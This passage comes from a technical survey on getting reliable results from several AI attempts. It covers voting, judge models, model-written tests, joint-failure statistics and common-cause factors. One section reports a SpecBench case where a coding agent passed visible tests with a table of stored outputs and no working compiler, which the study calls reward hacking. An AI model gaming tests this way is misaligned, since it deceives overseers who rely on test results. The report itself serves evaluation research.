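Checkers also reject correct work, which matters most when there are few attempts. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, another model checked a coding agent's bug repairs. With one attempt per bug, submitting every repair fixed 32.5% of the bugs, while submitting only those the checker rated at least 50% likely to be right fixed 25.1%. The best policy was to use no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two, and a stricter check for four or more.

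### Voting and weighted voting

Researchers call a vote over one model's answers self-consistency. It needs no checker, but if most of the attempts make the same error, the winning answer will contain it too. Votes on single steps have the same weakness.

A weighted vote gives some attempts more influence than others. The system adds up the weights of the attempts that gave each answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Suppose three attempts answer 15 with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and two answer 12 with weights of 0.9 and 0.8. A plain vote returns 15, but a weighted vote returns 12 because 12 has a total of 1.7 and 15 has 0.7. The weights can come from the model's own confidence or from a separate checker. Confidence helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and the model may be highly confident when it repeats a widespread misconception.

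Weights can also reflect each model's past accuracy. For yes-or-no questions and independent errors, the best weight for a model with accuracy $p$ is

$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the earlier example, three models have accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, and a plain vote is right 86.8% of the time. Their weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85, so the two weaker models can no longer outvote the strong one, and accuracy returns to 90%. If the weaker models are each 85% accurate, their weights are 1.73. Together they can outvote the strong model, so the weighted vote is right 95.2% of the time, the same as a plain vote.

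These weights are too high for models that share errors. If two 85% models always give the same answer, the second adds no information, but their combined weight is 3.47. That is enough to outvote the 90% model whenever they disagree with it, so accuracy falls to 85%. An engineer needs labelled questions to measure how much the models' errors overlap, as in Turkmen and colleagues' method.

### When more variety makes selection worse

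In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) had ten open models each write ten repairs per bug for 525 Java bugs from the Defects4J collection. They assumed that a developer would test only ten repairs per bug, and compared ways of choosing them. A bug counted as solved if at least one of the chosen repairs passed the tests.

| How the ten repairs were chosen | Bugs solved, five larger models | Bugs solved, all ten models |
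|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | 181 | 205 |
| As different from one another as possible | 153 | 157 |
| First one or two from each model | 116 | 97 |
| Most similar to all the other repairs | 40 | 22 |

Adding the five smaller models provided working repairs for 24 more bugs, but choosing by similarity then solved 18 fewer. Taking the same number of repairs from each model also did worse, because each larger model now supplied one repair instead of two. Only choosing for diversity did better, solving just four more bugs.

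Similarity probably did so badly because the ten repairs most similar to the rest also closely resemble one another, so testing all ten amounts to testing one idea. The researchers also measured similarity from the code's text, and programs that look alike can behave differently. The experiment differs from a normal vote because the developer checks ten repairs instead of accepting one. It shows that when tests are available but can be run on only some candidates, the system should pick candidates that differ from one another rather than the most typical ones.

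The following calculation shows how much the best choice of attempts depends on the selection rule. Suppose a model's usual approach is right 90% of the time on half of its tasks and never right on the other half. Four other approaches are each right 30% of the time on every task, and all wrong attempts at a given task produce the same answer. The system can use the usual approach five times or each of the five approaches once. The checkers in the table accept every right answer, and the system returns one of the accepted answers at random.

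| Selection rule | Usual approach five times | Five different approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker (coverage) | 50.0% | 86.8% |
| Checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers | 48.9% | 68.2% |
| Checker that accepts 50% of wrong answers | 47.4% | 49.5% |
| Majority vote | 49.6% | 20.3% |

Variety raises coverage by 37 points and lowers the vote's accuracy by 29. In this example, variety is worthwhile if a checker rejects at least about half of the wrong answers. With a reliable checker, an engineer can add approaches that are usually wrong but sometimes solve problems the others can't. If only a vote is available, each new approach has to be accurate enough that its wrong answers don't outvote correct ones. Variety harms a vote less when the wrong answers differ from one another. The best set to use with a checker can be the worst to use with a vote, as in the earlier example of three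 models whose errors overlap in different ways.

### Judge models

A judge model marks an attempt right or wrong, or scores several attempts so that the system can keep the best. Judging works best when checking is easier than solving. Finding a person who meets five conditions may take many web searches, while checking one candidate takes a few. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) found that, for several models, adding a checking agent raised accuracy faster than doing more searches.

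A judge shares errors with the attempts if it lacks the same facts or finds the same faulty argument convincing. Asking several judges doesn't remove those errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* analysed the verdicts of eight judge models on answers to the MATH-500 problems. At least six of the eight accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers.

As in other votes, a majority of judges amplifies whatever most of them decide. A majority of nine calls turns a 70% chance of acceptance into 90%, and a 30% chance into 10%. Let $F_k$ be the share of wrong answers that a majority of $k$ calls accepts, and $T_k$ the share of right ones. With many attempts at a task, extra calls lower the share of accepted answers that are right if

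$$\frac{F_k}{F_1}>\frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

On MATH-500, going from one judge call to nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The increase was proportionally larger for wrong answers, and the extra calls changed the system's accuracy by at most 0.3 points. On the science questions of GPQA, the same judges accepted fewer wrong answers by majority vote, and nine calls raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 attempts per question.

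A score can also work well on one kind of task and badly on another. Choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a set of judges and scoring models gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges' verdicts. On GPQA it gave about 43%, worse than a single judge's verdict. *FUSE* (2026) presents a way to combine checkers without labelled answers that allows for differences in their ability and overlap between their errors, but no weighting of the checkers' scores can reveal a mistake that every checker accepts.

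### Judges favour models like themselves

Using a judge from another company doesn't guarantee that its errors are different. Goel and colleagues tested this with the full version of CAPA, their similarity measure, which uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. If $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the two models' probabilities for option $o$, the observed agreement over a set $D$ of questions is

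$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o}p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

This is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that they give to the correct option. For questions with $m$ options, the agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

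These two values go into the earlier formula for CAPA. Suppose two models each assign the correct option an average probability of 70%, and each question has four options. They would agree 52% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 64% gives a CAPA of 0.12/0.48, or 0.25. Using probabilities avoids counting two models as completely disagreeing when one favors an option 51–49 and the other disfavors it 49–51.

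In the judging test, nine models judged the answers of 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges saw the written answers but no answer key. The researchers measured similarity separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Each judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation is legitimate, because strong judges resemble other strong models, which deserve higher marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained.

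For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5 7B, to be right, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right on 41% and the Llama model on 51%. If this judge had to choose between the two models' answers, it might often prefer the weaker model's.

Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They used 130 models' answers to MMLU-Pro and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured similarity within each group between models from different developers. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the pattern. If the trend has continued in current models, a strong judge is better at spotting ordinary errors but more likely to share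 the errors that strong models still make.

In a third experiment, stronger models learned from answers labelled by weaker models, and improved more when the two models' mistakes were less alike. All these results are correlations. To show that similarity itself causes the favouritism, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without changing its ability, and nobody has a good way to do that.

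### Tests that the model writes or can see

For programs, a system can ask the model to write tests and then run them. This is more reliable than asking for an opinion, but the tests may contain the same misunderstanding as the program. In the login example, a model that thinks only of the empty string may write a repair that rejects it and a test that submits it. The test then passes even though the null password still works. Another method generates many programs and many tests and looks for agreement between them, but if most of them share a misreading, the method favors programs that contain it. Tests written by a different model that sees the specification but not the program may avoid some of these errors.

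Stroebl and colleagues used only tests written by people. They expect model-written tests to also reject some correct programs, but leave open how much this would change their results.

Even good tests become less informative when agents can see them and keep revising until they pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests of single features. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combine the same features and calculated the difference between the two pass rates. For a database, the visible tests separately check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test does all three in one query.

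The agents included Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, which makes this better evidence about recent systems than the HumanEval results. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search methods that the researchers tried. Stronger models generally had smaller gaps, and gaps grew with task size. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the reference program's length, although length explained only a fifth of the variation.

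One of the search methods, AIDE, develops several versions of a program and favours those with the highest visible scores. On a task to write a C compiler, it had to choose between these two versions by Codex:

| Version | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Real compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Table of stored outputs, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

The second version contained no compiler. Codex had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in the table. Because this version passed more visible tests, AIDE's selection rule chose it and discarded a useful attempt that the search had produced.

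Zhao and colleagues call every gap "reward hacking", but they found that such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but failed when combined. For example, one database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Its grouping code couldn't use columns from a joined table.

Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. More thorough visible tests had mixed effects. Adding tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but raised it on the C compiler task by 25 points. The search steps build on one another, so these results don't measure the effect of independent retries. But choosing the highest visible score from many separate attempts carries the same risk, because a larger set is more likely to include a program that passes the tests without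 doing the job.

An engineer can reduce this risk by hiding some tests from the agents and using them only to choose among finished programs. In the compiler example, an engineer using hidden tests would have chosen the real compiler. If the agents then receive the results and revise their work, those tests are no longer hidden, and the engineer needs new ones for the next choice.

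## How far independence can be measured and guaranteed

Before relying on several attempts, an engineer can run them on tasks with known answers and count how often they all fail together. The count gives a range for the joint failure rate on that kind of task, and the range narrows as the number of tasks grows. But no experiment can prove that attempts will always fail independently.

### Counting joint failures

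The engineer runs every type of attempt on the same set of tasks and records each pass or fail in a table, with a row for each task and a column for each attempt. The joint failures of a combination of attempts are the rows where all of its columns show a fail.

Suppose a model's first attempt fails on 100 of 500 bugs, and the engineer has three candidates for a second attempt.

| Second attempt | Its own failures | Joint failures expected under independence | Joint failures counted | Joint failure rate, with 95% interval |
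|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 100 | 20 | 80 | 16% (13% to 20%) |
| Prompt that requires another algorithm | 120 | 24 | 65 | 13% (10% to 16%) |
| Different model | 150 | 30 | 50 | 10% (7.5% to 13%) |

The plain retry has the highest solve rate on its own and the different model has the lowest, but the different model leaves the fewest bugs unsolved. It is therefore the best choice if reliable tests can identify the working repair.

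The intervals use the Clopper-Pearson method, which suits small counts because it uses exact binomial probabilities. The upper end is the rate at which a count at or below the observed one would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the rate at which a count at or above it would have the same chance. The lowest of many counts is partly luck, so an engineer who compares many combinations should choose one using half of the tasks and measure its joint failure rate on the other half.

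Repeated runs on one task don't count as extra tasks. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read the European Chemicals Agency's web pages for nine substances and list the hazard codes, ten times per substance. On the seven substances with several codes, a small Qwen model failed in 30 of 70 runs, all on three substances that it got wrong every time. Counting the runs as 70 separate tasks puts the failure rate between 31% and 55%, but counting them as seven substances puts it between 10% and 82%. When the researchers recounted by substance, they could no longer tell whether a vote of the three models did better or worse than the best single model.

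Gaps in the matrix can also bias the count. In Chen's free-response science test, only 79 of 130 questions had a usable answer from all 18 models, because models refused some questions or ran out of space. The models that did answer the other 51 were much less accurate on them, so the true co-failure rate is probably higher than the reported 12.7%.

Some measures of overlap between failures depend heavily on how often each attempt fails. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, report that two copies of one Mistral model both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. But if one agent fails on 20% of tasks and another on 10%, this percentage can't exceed 50, even when the second agent fails only where the first does. It can therefore rank two pairs of agents in the wrong order, a problem that the plain count of joint failures doesn't have.

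An engineer who knows only how often single models and pairs fail might fit a statistical model to estimate how often larger groups fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that more data can make such an estimate more misleading. In the earlier example of three models that each fail on half the tasks, a statistical model that assumes independence predicts that all three fail together on 12.5% of tasks, but the true rate could be 25%. If it is, adding tasks narrows the uncertainty interval around 12.5% until it excludes the true rate.

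Their alternative is to calculate the worst case that fits everything measured so far. They tested it on a pipeline of four stages that must all succeed. With ten measured quantities, equal to the number of single stages plus the number of pairs, the guaranteed success rate was 24.6%. Four more measurements raised it to 41.2%. If all the components have run on the same tasks, counting their joint results directly is simpler.

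### How many tasks it takes

Seeing no joint failures doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is $\beta$, all $n$ tasks escape joint failure with probability $(1-\beta)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$\beta_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% at each end, which raises the 3 to 3.7. Chen's 130 multiple-choice questions without a joint failure therefore give an upper limit of about 3% rather than 2.3%.

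| Joint failures counted | Tasks needed to show a rate below 1% | Tasks needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

An engineer should plan for more than the minimum of 3,000 tasks. Even if the true rate is 0.05%, half the target, a test of 3,000 tasks has a 78% chance of producing at least one joint failure, and it would then not show that the rate is below 0.1%. Such tests are expensive for long agent tasks. At $300 per attempt, the budget for an Erdős problem, one attempt at each of 3,000 tasks would cost up to $900,000.

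Estimating a rare failure rate precisely takes even more runs than bounding it. In their study of the juggler and sugar problems, Kim and colleagues calculate that about ten million runs are needed to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within a standard error of one in a million. They reduce the number by testing the inputs that fail most often. The software starts with random versions of a problem, notes which names and numbers appear in the failures, and draws those more often in the next round. It then corrects for the uneven sampling by weighting each failure. With $N$ sampled versions, the estimated failure rate is

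$$\frac{w_1e_1+w_2e_2+\dots+w_Ne_N}{N},\qquad w_i=\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 if the answer to version $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, $p_i$ is the version's normal probability, and $q_i$ is its probability under the new sampling. If a version normally has a 1% chance of appearing and the software draws it half the time, each failure on it counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs for the same precision. On another problem, it needed 3.7 times fewer runs for votes over four attempts and 16 times fewer for votes over 16 attempts, because the failures that remain after larger votes are mainly the concentrated ones. The method needs problems for which software can generate variants with known correct answers, which rules out most real bug reports. It also can't shift towards failures until it has found some.

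### A limit on the gain from combining models

A lower limit on the co-failure rate gives an upper limit on what any vote, router or judge can gain by choosing among the models' answers. If $\beta_{\text{lo}}$ is the lower end of the interval and $a_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of the best single model, then

$$\text{gain}\le(1-\beta_{\text{lo}})-a_{\text{best}}$$

Chen calls this limit a certificate because it holds, at a stated confidence level, before anyone builds the selector. In his programming test, the best of 18 models solved 52 of 63 problems (82.5%), and all 18 failed on five. The confidence interval for the share of problems that every model fails starts at 2.6%, so the certificate limits a selector's gain over the best model to 14.9 points.

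That figure assumes the best model's accuracy is exactly 82.5%. The model was tested on only 63 problems, so its true accuracy could be as low as about 71%, which would raise the limit to about 27 points. Chen allows for this by giving the accuracy its own confidence bound. Counting the problems that the best model got wrong and some other model got right gives a tighter limit. There were six, and the upper end of the interval for six out of 63 is about 20%.

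The certificate is uninformative when the models never all fail on the same task. On the multiple-choice science questions, the lower limit on the co-failure rate is zero, so the certificate only caps the gain at the best model's error rate of 15.4%.

### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

Some uses require failure rates far below what a few thousand tasks can show. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft controls that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once in ten billion hours. At that rate, testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

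Redundancy would avoid this problem if the programs were known to fail independently. Suppose three programs run once per second and each fails once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, two or more fail on the same run about three times in a trillion, so a majority vote has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in a given hour. Five weeks of testing without a failure would support the one-in-a-million figure for each program, and the hourly figure would follow by multiplication. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere between zero and about 1%, using Butler and Finelli's rough upper limit.

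The multiplication depends on an assumption that is as hard to test as the system itself. If $E_i$ is the event that program $i$ fails, the vote fails with probability

$$P_{\text{sys}}=P(E_1\wedge E_2)+P(E_1\wedge E_3)+P(E_2\wedge E_3)-2P(E_1\wedge E_2\wedge E_3)$$

No pair can fail together more often than the vote fails. If the vote has to fail less than once in a billion runs, every pair has to fail together less often than that too, so measuring a pair's joint failure rate takes as long as measuring the vote's failure rate.

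A long test without joint failures can therefore be misleading. In one of their examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours. Independence would imply about three joint failures in ten billion hours, but the true rate is one in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. The engineer would then believe the system was about 300 times more reliable than it is. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can refute independence but can't confirm it for systems this reliable.

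The same arithmetic applies to AI systems with more modest targets. If three attempts each fail on 0.1% of tasks, independence predicts that two or more will fail together on about three tasks in a million. Three thousand tasks without a joint failure show only that the joint failure rate is below 0.1%. Directly showing that the rate is as low as three in a million would take about a million tasks.

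Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993. In their 2011 review of the debate, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they maintain that limits exist but reject the idea of a single numerical limit for all software. The lowest failure rate that testing can support depends on the system and the budget. Faster computers allow more simulated tests, but the main doubt then becomes whether the test software and its answers are correct.

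As an exception, Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input per month could meet their standard after 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Many AI tasks are closer to this case than to flight control, since they arrive slowly and an engineer can run thousands of tests in parallel. But each test needs a known answer, and producing a million reliable answers may be harder than running the model.

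Another reply is to look for evidence that a program has no faults, rather than that it rarely fails. Littlewood and Strigini argue that proofs and careful development practices are better at supporting a claim that a program has no faults than a claim that it fails at a particular rate. Littlewood and John Rushby applied the idea to pairs in which one program is complex and the other may be perfect. Suppose an AI agent fails on one task in 1,000, and a simple backup program has a 1% chance of containing any fault. A perfect backup never fails, so even if a faulty one failed every time the agent did, the chance of both failing on a task would be at most one in 100,000, as long as the agent's failure rate is the same whether or not the backup has a fault. The calculation doesn't assume that the two programs fail independently, but the 1% is a judgement about the backup that no short test can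 confirm.

### Common-cause factors

Safety engineers often allow for shared failures instead of assuming independence. They estimate the share of each component's failures that comes from causes affecting the whole group, such as a flood that stops every pump. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes this share, Fleming's beta factor, as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. Despite its name, it differs from the co-failure rate β, so it appears here as γ:

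$$\gamma=\frac{\lambda_{\text{shared}}}{\lambda_{\text{shared}}+\lambda_{\text{independent}}}$$

where each $\lambda$ is a failure rate. If each attempt fails on 10% of tasks and γ is 0.1, then 1% of tasks defeat every attempt. Two attempts both fail on 1.8% of tasks, and even five attempts all fail on slightly more than 1%.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the factor to AI models that review other models' work. For models from seven companies, the largest value consistent with the data is about 0.46, compared with roughly 0.005 to 0.05 expected under IEC 61508 for programmable electronics of different designs. The true gap could be smaller. At a value of 0.46, if each reviewer misses 10% of faults, at least 4.6% of faults get past all of them.

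Tunctürk and colleagues used the factor in their study of hazard codes, and also allowed for failures in the step that combines the answers. If at least two models fail with probability $\Phi$ and the combining step fails with probability $\theta_V$, the system fails with probability

$$\theta_V+(1-\theta_V)\,\Phi$$

Adding more models can't bring the upper estimate of the system's failure rate below $\theta_V$, the failure rate of the combining step. When the combining step never failed, raising γ from 0 (independent models) to 1 increased the estimate only from 6.1% to 7.1%. When the combining step failed 5% of the time, the estimate for independent models rose from 6.1% to 10.8%.

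γ had a small effect partly because it was applied to the failures of the strongest model, GPT-5-mini, which never failed in the test. Two weaker models could always fail together and outvote GPT-5-mini, and γ defined this way would not reflect it. An engineer who uses such a factor still needs the pass-fail matrix to see which models share failures.

### Why a measured rate may not carry over

The joint failure rate depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a set of attempts all fail on 1% of routine bugs and 20% of difficult ones. If 10% of the bugs in a test set are difficult, the joint failure rate is 2.9%. If half of the bugs in actual use are difficult, the rate is 10.5% with the same models and prompts. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore measure failure rates separately for each kind of task and weight them by how often that kind occurs in use. This corrects for a change in the mix, but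 not for kinds of task that were missing from the test. Switching from multiple choice to free response can also raise the co-failure rate from near zero to a substantial level.

A measurement of independence can also become outdated when models change. The hazard-code study used names for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash that didn't specify a dated version, so the same names may later refer to different models. Updates can remove failures from both models or introduce new ones that they share. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recommends measuring independence again whenever a model is updated. An engineer who keeps the old task set can do this with little effort, but needs some new tasks in case the old ones were in the updated model's training data.

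Wrong answer keys limit how low a co-failure rate a test can measure. If 0.5% of the keys are wrong and the models answer those tasks correctly, the measured rate can't fall below 0.5%, so an engineer can't show that the true rate is below 0.1%, however many tasks the test contains. Errors in reading the answers have similar effects. An early version of Chen's grader looked for the first letter of an answer and misread models that wrote long explanations, which distorted one model's accuracy by 26 points.

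Filtering out doubtful tasks can narrow the range of tasks a result applies to. Chen's check of the published solutions left 63 of 140 programming problems, and most of the others dropped out because they had no short solution in Python. The measured rate therefore applies to problems with short Python solutions.

### Causes that the attempts share

According to Ghanem, models can become dependent on one another through overlapping training data, common ancestry, similar later training, and shared prompts, search sources and tools. Checks can also share weaknesses if they all rely on a model's judgement or compare the work with the same faulty specification.

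A shared fault can make an otherwise reliable vote fail. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates decisions that need two of three reviewers to agree. Without a shared fault, the group failed in about 1% of cases or fewer. It failed in 99.6% of cases when all three received the same false observation, and in 97.8% when they received the same faulty tool result. Each reviewer alone was misled about nine times in ten, and the majority rule raised the failure rate further.

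The table gives a judgement of how each method affects each shared cause, based on how the methods work and the experiments so far.

| Shared cause | Plain retry | Varied prompt | Decomposition | Different models | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear or wrong task statement | Leaves it | Weakens it if prompts try different readings | Leaves it | Weakens it if the models read the task differently | Leaves it |
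| Gaps and errors in training data | Leaves them | Removes a gap if the prompt supplies the missing fact | Leaves them | Weakens them | Weakens them if the agents can look up facts |
| Common model ancestry | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Removes it if the models are truly unrelated | Leaves it unless the models differ |
| A model's usual approach | Weakens it slightly | Weakens it if the prompt requires another method | Weakens it if the parts need different methods | Weakens it | Weakens it if each agent gets its own strategy |
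| Faulty tools or environment | Removes temporary faults only | Leaves them | Leaves them | Leaves them | Removes them if the agents have separate, different tools |
| Faulty checker or answer key | Leaves it | Leaves it | Weakens it if each part has its own sound check | Leaves it | Leaves it |

An engineer can use the table to add methods that cover different rows. For example, running an unrelated model with a different search tool addresses more causes than running five related models with the same tool. But no method in the table reliably fixes a faulty task statement or checker, because every attempt uses the same ones. Attempts can also share an error from an earlier step. In the hazard-code system, one agent looks for the right web page and another captures it as images before the three models read it. If the images show the wrong substance, all three models read the wrong page, and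 voting can't recover the right codes.

### Help from outside the models

Clarifying the task is often the easiest way to remove a shared failure. In the login example, adding "reject an empty or missing password" to the specification gives every attempt a requirement it would otherwise lack. The person who wrote the task may need to supply this requirement, because more attempts can produce different guesses about the intended behaviour without showing which is right.

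New evidence can correct an error in source material that all the attempts share. If three models read the same outdated page about a chemical, a fourth reading of that page won't reveal the error, but a current regulatory record could. The new source has to be independent of the old one, since two websites may have copied the same record.

A formal proof replaces the judgement of another model with a mechanical check of every step. For a program, it can cover all permitted inputs instead of a sample. But it covers only the property someone wrote down. For example, a proof that a login program rejects the empty string as a password doesn't show that it rejects a null password.

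Physical tests compare a proposal with the world rather than with a written answer. Several models may agree that a new material will withstand a certain load because they all learned the same incorrect value. The result of loading a sample until it breaks doesn't depend on that value, although a badly calibrated instrument could distort every measurement.

People can notice that a specification asks for the wrong thing, and they may fail on different inputs than AI models do. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sending cases on which the models disagree to a human reviewer, and treating the reviewer as another component with its own failure rate. They didn't test this. It would miss cases where every model gives the same wrong answer, so the reviewer also needs a random sample of the cases on which the models agree. Ghanem points out that a reviewer who reads a model's verdict before forming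 a view is no longer independent of it. An engineer can have reviewers record their own answers before seeing the model's, and add those answers to the pass-fail matrix as another column.
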